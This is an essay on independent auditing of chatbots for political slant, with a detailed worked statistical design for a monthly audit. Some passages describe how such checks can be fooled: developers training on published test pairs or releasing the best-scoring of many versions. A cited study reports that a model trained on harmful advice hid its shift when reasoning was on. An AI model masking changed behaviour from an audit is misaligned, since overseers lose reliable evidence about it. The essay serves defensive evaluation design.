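The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and covered a period that began in August 2023, so some of the conduct they described was more than a year old. The act leaves many terms open to interpretation, and auditors often used definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platforms' managers. For chatbots, the equivalent would be an auditor confirming that OpenAI followed its own definition of objectivity. That would be useful, since outsiders can't verify it today, but it wouldn't settle whether the definition is fair.

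### Who chooses and pays the auditor

| Rule | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the findings | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law | The employer or the tool's vendor | The public, in summary | No duty to change the tool |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The public, without confidential parts | The platform must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why not |
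| Blackburn draft | Not stated | The FTC | No stated duty to change the system |

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. To limit this, the Digital Services Act bars fees that depend on the result, engagements longer than ten years, and auditors who have sold the platform certain other services in the past year.

Better evidence on the problem comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution audits that factories in the Indian state of Gujarat arranged and paid for themselves. The auditors regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an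 illegal reading as legal, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

The same arrangement could work for chatbots. Companies would pay into a fund, an independent body would assign auditors at random, and a second team would regrade a sample of the saved answers. Regrading is less conclusive than taking a second reading at a chimney, because even honest graders disagree about slant. But it would expose an auditor who consistently graded its client more leniently than the second team did.

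Parts of such a system now exist in California. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the state passed two laws that month, one on certifying independent AI evaluators and one on registering AI auditors. They also describe a voluntary accord in which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and other companies promised President Trump that they would use external auditors. The accord concerns the safety of the most advanced models. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes a separate House bill, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, that would require audits of the developers of those models. None of these measures is about political slant, but certified auditors with access could check for it later.

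### Access for independent researchers

Researchers who monitor without a mandate often break a company's rules to do it. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have prohibited users from extracting the chatbot's output automatically, which a weekly audit of the app does. The federal government doesn't have this problem because the GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

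Outside auditors now face less risk of prosecution in the United States. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed auditing platforms in 2014, and other researchers challenged the federal computer-misuse law in court. In 2020 a judge held that violating a website's terms of service for research on discrimination isn't a crime under that law. But a company can still sue an auditor for breach of contract or close the auditor's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that collected political ads. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT used the same kind of tool, and OpenAI could have responded the same way.

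In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Companies could still act against real abuse. The proposal doesn't settle who decides what counts as good faith, but they suggest that an independent party vet researchers or review suspensions, because a company might otherwise admit only researchers friendly to it.

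EU law requires part of this. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must let qualifying researchers use their public data, and vetted researchers can request internal data through a national regulator. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to public data and its terms banned them from collecting that data automatically.

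Such a law would meet much of Cato's objection, because no official would have to grade a political answer. It could require companies to announce every change to a chatbot's model or system prompt, keep old versions available for comparison for a year or two, and allow automated testing at a reasonable rate. Researchers of any political persuasion could then apply their own standards. But the law wouldn't fund the audits, and a public fund would again raise the question of who decides which audits deserve money. It still looks like the option in this debate that provides the most information relative to the political power it hands over.

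### Developers who train to a known test

Developers can optimise for a fixed test, whoever runs the audit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Training could inflate a chatbot's score without such deliberate cheating. Anthropic has published its 1,350 test pairs, so any developer can train on them, and some may end up in training data by accident.

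Training for balance isn't wrong in itself. Phan and colleagues trained a small model on prompts different from Anthropic's pairs, and it also did better on those pairs, presumably because it had learned something general. But a model that had memorised good answers to the pairs could get the same score and treat every other topic as before, so auditors can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

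Developers can also raise a score without any training, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. Suppose a company runs 27 equally good versions through Anthropic's test, each with a true pass rate of 95 percent. Chance moves each score by about 0.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about twice that far above the average, at roughly 96.2 percent. That 1.2-point gain is larger than some of the gaps between companies in Anthropic's 2025 results.

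An auditor can guard against both by writing new questions for every round and keeping them secret until the round is over. If a chatbot passes 98 percent of the public pairs but only 90 percent of several hundred new ones, either it has learned the public pairs or the new ones are harder. The auditor can find out which by giving both sets to a model that predates the public pairs. If that model's score also drops by eight points, the new questions are just harder.

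If the questions are secret, critics can't object to a badly chosen pair. The auditor can address this by letting experts from both parties inspect each set in confidence before it is used, then publishing it after its last use with all the answers and grades. Researchers who test through the API should also assume that the company can read and keep every question they send, so they can't count on a question staying secret after its first use.

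## A monthly audit worked through with numbers

This section uses a hypothetical audit with invented scores. A small research team tests the same chatbot every month for a year, through the app and with memory switched off. The team sends 600 pairs of opposite requests, ten on each of 60 political topics, and counts how many pairs the chatbot treats evenly.

### Choosing the questions

The team needs topics that people really ask about, in the words they really use. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of prompts for testing how models help with writing, found such topics by gathering 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real chatbot conversations, grouping similar messages, and picking out the political issues. It then gave each issue a neutral, a positive and a negative version. It also turned real requests into 3,916 writing templates, which Bruinsma and colleagues adapted for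 their Swedish audit. The team won't run out of requests, because combining 60 topics with these templates gives about 235,000.

But chat logs go out of date. One of the five sets comes from people who were given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their questions are a poor guide to what voters ask in 2026. The team therefore checks its topics against current polls on which issues matter most to voters, as Cen and colleagues did for the 2024 election. It also publishes two averages, one that weights all topics equally and one that weights them by their share of real political questions. If a tenth of those questions are about immigration, equal weighting still gives immigration only a sixtieth of the score.

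Four of the ten pairs on each topic ask for a piece of writing, three ask for the evidence behind a position, and three are loaded questions of the kind OpenAI uses. Each topic also has one plain question, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" A plain question has no opposite, so the team scores each of these 60 answers on its own.

### Anchors and secret questions

Six of the ten pairs on each topic are anchors, which the team sends in exactly the same words every month. The team keeps the other four secret, uses them for one month, and then publishes them. Across all topics, that makes 360 anchor pairs and 240 secret ones.

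The anchors show whether the chatbot has changed, but the company could train on them, so the audit also uses secret pairs to detect this. The comparison works only if both sets are equally hard, so the team prepares all 3,240 pairs for the year in advance and randomly picks which become anchors. If the chatbot later scores well above its secret-pair results on the anchors, it has probably learned the anchors. The company could also train on thousands of other combinations of topic and template, but a model that handles all of those evenly has more or less learned to be even-handed.

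Events will make some anchors outdated. When Joe Biden left the presidential race on July 21, 2024, Cen and colleagues added questions about Kamala Harris two days later and kept asking about Biden to continue the older series. Keeping an old question works as long as it still makes sense. Once a bill has passed, a request to argue for or against it no longer makes sense, and the team should retire that request.

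Two reviewers who haven't seen the scores make that decision. Otherwise the team might drop a question because the chatbot's answers to it had changed, which is what the audit is meant to detect. The replacement runs alongside the old question for a month, and every comparison between two months uses only questions that the team asked in both. If the team simply swapped 18 of the 360 anchors for ones that the chatbot passes 20 points more often, the average would rise by one point with no change in the chatbot.

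### How small a change the audit can detect

Suppose the chatbot answers each of the 600 pairs once and the grader judges 90 percent of them even-handed. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 600) = 0.024

or 2.4 points either way.

A comparison of two months is less precise, because chance affects both scores. The usual aim is an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That requires a change of 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 guard against false alarms and 0.84 provide the 80 percent chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the minimum detectable drift. With 600 new pairs each month it is

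2.8 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 600) = 0.048

or 4.8 points. A fall from 90 to 87 percent would probably go unnoticed.

Much of that noise comes from the draw of questions, since one month's set may happen to be harder than the next. Sending the same pairs again removes it. If r is the correlation between a pair's results in the two months, the formula becomes

2.8 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − r) / 600)

and with r = 0.6 the smallest detectable change drops to 3.1 points. A correlation of 0.6 means that about 518 pairs pass in both months, 38 fail in both, and 22 switch in each direction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this kind of gain "free", because it costs no extra queries.

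### What repetition buys

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from differences between questions and one from randomness in the answers. Asking every question K times divides the second part by K but does not change the first.

The correlation gives the split. If the chatbot hasn't changed, two answers to the same pair resemble each other only because the question is the same, so r = 0.6 means that the questions account for 60 percent of the variance. The margin of error for one month is then

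1.96 × √(0.09 × (0.6 + 0.4 / K) / 600)

which is 2.4 points with one answer per prompt, 2.0 with five and 1.9 with twenty. A million repetitions would still leave it at 1.9.

Repetition is worth far more in a comparison of two months on the same questions, because the part that it can't reduce cancels out. These are the smallest changes, in points, that the audit would detect 80 percent of the time:

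| Questions | One answer each | Five answers each | Twenty answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 new pairs every month | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| The same 600 pairs | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| The same 360 pairs (the anchors) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across many tests of ability. On a coding test with 164 questions, a researcher who ignored the overlap in questions could tell two models apart only if their scores differed by at least 11 points. Matching the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

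Metaxa and Engler advise fifteen to twenty-five repetitions, but the team in this example uses five. Their advice suits a finding about a single prompt, such as how often the chatbot refuses one question. An average over hundreds of pairs doesn't need a precise result for each pair.

The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic to rely on, because they assume that a change affects all pairs alike and that nothing else varies. Kaplan ran one unmodified model on different servers and got results that differed by up to about 3 points. So the team starts with what Kaplan calls a null test. It runs the whole audit twice in the first week, when the true difference should be zero. In Kaplan's study of 40 versions and settings of two small models, the two runs on the main test differed significantly in only two cases, about as many as chance would produce. If the team's own two runs differ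 by 2 points, it should not announce a change of 1.8 points.

The score on the secret pairs is less precise because the pairs are new every month. If the anchors scored 6 points higher than the secret pairs, one month of results would usually be enough to detect the gap, and six months would be enough to detect a gap of 4 points.

Ten pairs about guns aren't ten independent tests, because a chatbot that mishandles one will often mishandle the others. This matters little if the team draws conclusions only about its 60 topics. If it wants to draw conclusions about political topics in general, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the margin of error grows from 2.4 points to 3.3. On a real reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for correlated results tripled the standard error. The Python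 library *evalci* (2026) handles matched questions, grouped questions and multiple comparisons, so the team doesn't have to program these calculations itself.

### The part of the error that comes from the grader

More questions can't remove error that comes from the choice of grader, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the effect of this error and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in tests of safety and political ideology. If the same held here, the margin of 2.4 points would be about 5 to 8 points.

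This result and Kaplan's finding that the grader contributed only 2 to 16 percent of the variability can both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Kaplan had one grader score the same replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time, whereas Messing compared different graders. The choice of grader has a large effect on whether the chatbot scores 90 or 84 percent. It has much less effect on whether the score falls from March to April, provided that the grader stays the same and doesn't overlook the kind of change that occurred.

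The team therefore uses two graders from different companies and puts a wider margin on the monthly level than on the monthly change. A second grader is a better use of money than more repetition. In Messing's safety test, three graders with three wordings of the prompt cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 percent and raised the cost to 120 times that of the simplest design.

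### Time and money

The 600 pairs contain 1,200 prompts, so collecting five answers to each takes 6,000 queries. At the limit of 150 queries per three hours that Wang and colleagues set themselves, this takes five days, and the plain questions take another six hours. The team sends every prompt once a day, in random order, so that a change to the chatbot in the middle of the week shows up as a difference between days. Collecting twenty answers per prompt would take twenty days, and the first and last answers might come from different versions of the chatbot.

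The team also sends the prompts through the API to learn whether this cheaper route could replace the app. If each prompt has 150 tokens and each answer has 1,000, including the hidden reasoning that companies charge for, the audit uses 0.9 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. The prices below come from OpenAI's list for its GPT-6 models, which predates GPT-6.2; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*; and Google Cloud's December 2026 list.

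| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 6,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $309 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $247 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $124 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $62 |

Both graders, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Sol, would grade each of the 3,000 pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 12,000 gradings. At 2,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens per grading, this would add about $144. Each monthly audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $390 including grading, or less than $5,000 a year. Long reasoning could multiply that figure, and web search adds to it. Cen and colleagues spent 17 percent of their $33,482 on search services. However, Anthropic's rate card lists a 50 percent discount for requests that can wait for batch processing.

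People cost more than tokens. If six raters spend two minutes on each of 400 answers, that alone takes 80 hours.

### False alarms

An average over 60 topics can hide a change on one of them, so the team also compares each topic's result with its result from the month before. That makes 720 comparisons a year. Even if the chatbot never changed, a test at the 5 percent significance level would raise about 36 false alarms a year, or three a month, and a journalist could report any of them as a real change.

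The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so a topic counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real changes. Wang and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction for their 63 comparisons. To apply it here, the audit team sorts the month's 60 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/60, the second with 0.05 × 2/60, and so on. It finds the last p-value that falls below its limit and flags that topic and all the ones before it. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flags should be false.

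Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.012. Their limits are 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025 and 0.0033, so the team flags the first three topics, whereas it would have flagged only the first with the simple correction.

Either way, the audit can reliably detect only large changes in a single topic, because each topic has just six anchor pairs, or 30 graded pairs of answers a month. Under the simple correction, a topic's pass rate would have to fall by about 20 percentage points, for example from 27 of 30 to 21, before the audit would probably flag it. A team that cares most about immigration should give that topic more anchor pairs.

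### Telling a step from a slow drift

Comparisons with the previous month are also bad at detecting slow drift, because each monthly change is too small to notice. Factories have the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and since the 1950s engineers have dealt with it by keeping a running total. The team takes the average of the first few months as a baseline, subtracts it from each month's anchor score, and adds up the differences.

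In this example the baseline is 90. One chatbot drops to 88 in month 4 and stays there, while another loses 0.4 points every month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after a step | 90 | 90 | 90 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
| Score under drift | 90 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
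| Running total | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −4.0 | −6.0 | −8.4 | −11.2 |

The two totals are equal in months 5 and 6, but after a step the total falls in a straight line, whereas under drift it falls faster each month. The bend at the start of the straight line shows when the step happened.

A common alarm rule ignores the first half of a standard error of deviation each month and raises the alarm when the rest adds up to more than four standard errors. With five answers per prompt, the anchor score has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the limit is 1.8 points, and both chatbots would cross it in month 5. Under textbook conditions, an unchanged chatbot would set off this alarm about once in 14 years.

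Cen and colleagues found irregular variation even in models that had no web access and were set to answer without randomness. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku, so the team should set each chatbot's limit from its own null test.

### What to publish

A report for one invented month might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of balance | Equal treatment for the pairs, fair coverage for the plain questions |
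| Even-handed pairs | 90%, ±2.0 points, before allowing for the choice of grader |
| Pairs that failed | Conservative side served worse in 6.3%, liberal side in 3.7% |
| Refusals and plain questions | A separate score for each |
| Change in the anchors | −0.4 points since last month |
| Anchors compared with secret pairs | Anchors 1.1 points higher, within chance |
| Access route | App, free account, memory off, web search on, default reasoning |
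| Dates | March 2 to 6, one full round a day |
| Versions | Model name in the app, its stated knowledge cutoff, both graders, the team's own software |
| Answers | All of them, with the grades and the retired questions |

The separate scores matter because a single score can hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of them had clearly shifted. In this audit, the headline figure of 90 percent would hide a gap of 2.6 points between the two sides. The margin of error on that gap is about 2.1 points, so the chatbot probably serves conservatives slightly worse.

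The audit report shouldn't describe the fall of 0.4 points as "no change". Kaplan recommends stating how large a change is still possible. The fall has a standard error of 0.63 points, so the 90 percent interval runs from −1.4 to +0.6, and the report can say that any change was probably smaller than 1.4 points.

The audit records the reasoning setting because reasoning can hide a shift. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model seemed no more self-interested than a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it scored 30 points worse on the same questions. Nobody has shown this for political slant, but many apps let users choose how long the model reasons.

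Publishing the answers lets critics regrade them under another definition. The website that Dai and colleagues built for AI Watchman is a good example to follow. A visitor who clicks on a topic sees each answer with its date, the model that gave it, and a link to the exact version of the Wikipedia page in the prompt.

### After an alarm

The team should first look for a cause in its own process. It checks its log for changes to its accounts or software and has the graders rescore some of last month's answers. If the new scores differ from the original ones, the grading has changed.

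Next the team repeats the test on the flagged topic. Twenty new answers to each of the six anchor pairs take 240 queries, and five answers to each of ten pairs the company has never seen take another 100. Both fit into seven hours. The team should estimate the size of the change from these new answers alone, because it picked the topic for its extreme result that month, and such results tend to shrink when repeated.

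If the change holds up, the team reads the answers to see which side now gets less, then sends the same questions through the API and with web search off. A change that appears only in the app with search on probably comes from the sources or the search tool, while one that appears everywhere points to the model. These tests narrow down the cause but don't prove it, so the team sends its evidence to the company and asks what it changed.

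The team should give the company a fixed time to answer, perhaps a week, and then publish with or without a reply. In the last days before an election a week is too long, so the deadline should be one day. In its first report, the team should say when the answers changed, by how much and in whose favour. If the company later explains the cause or reverses the change, the team should add that to the record and keep the old answers online.
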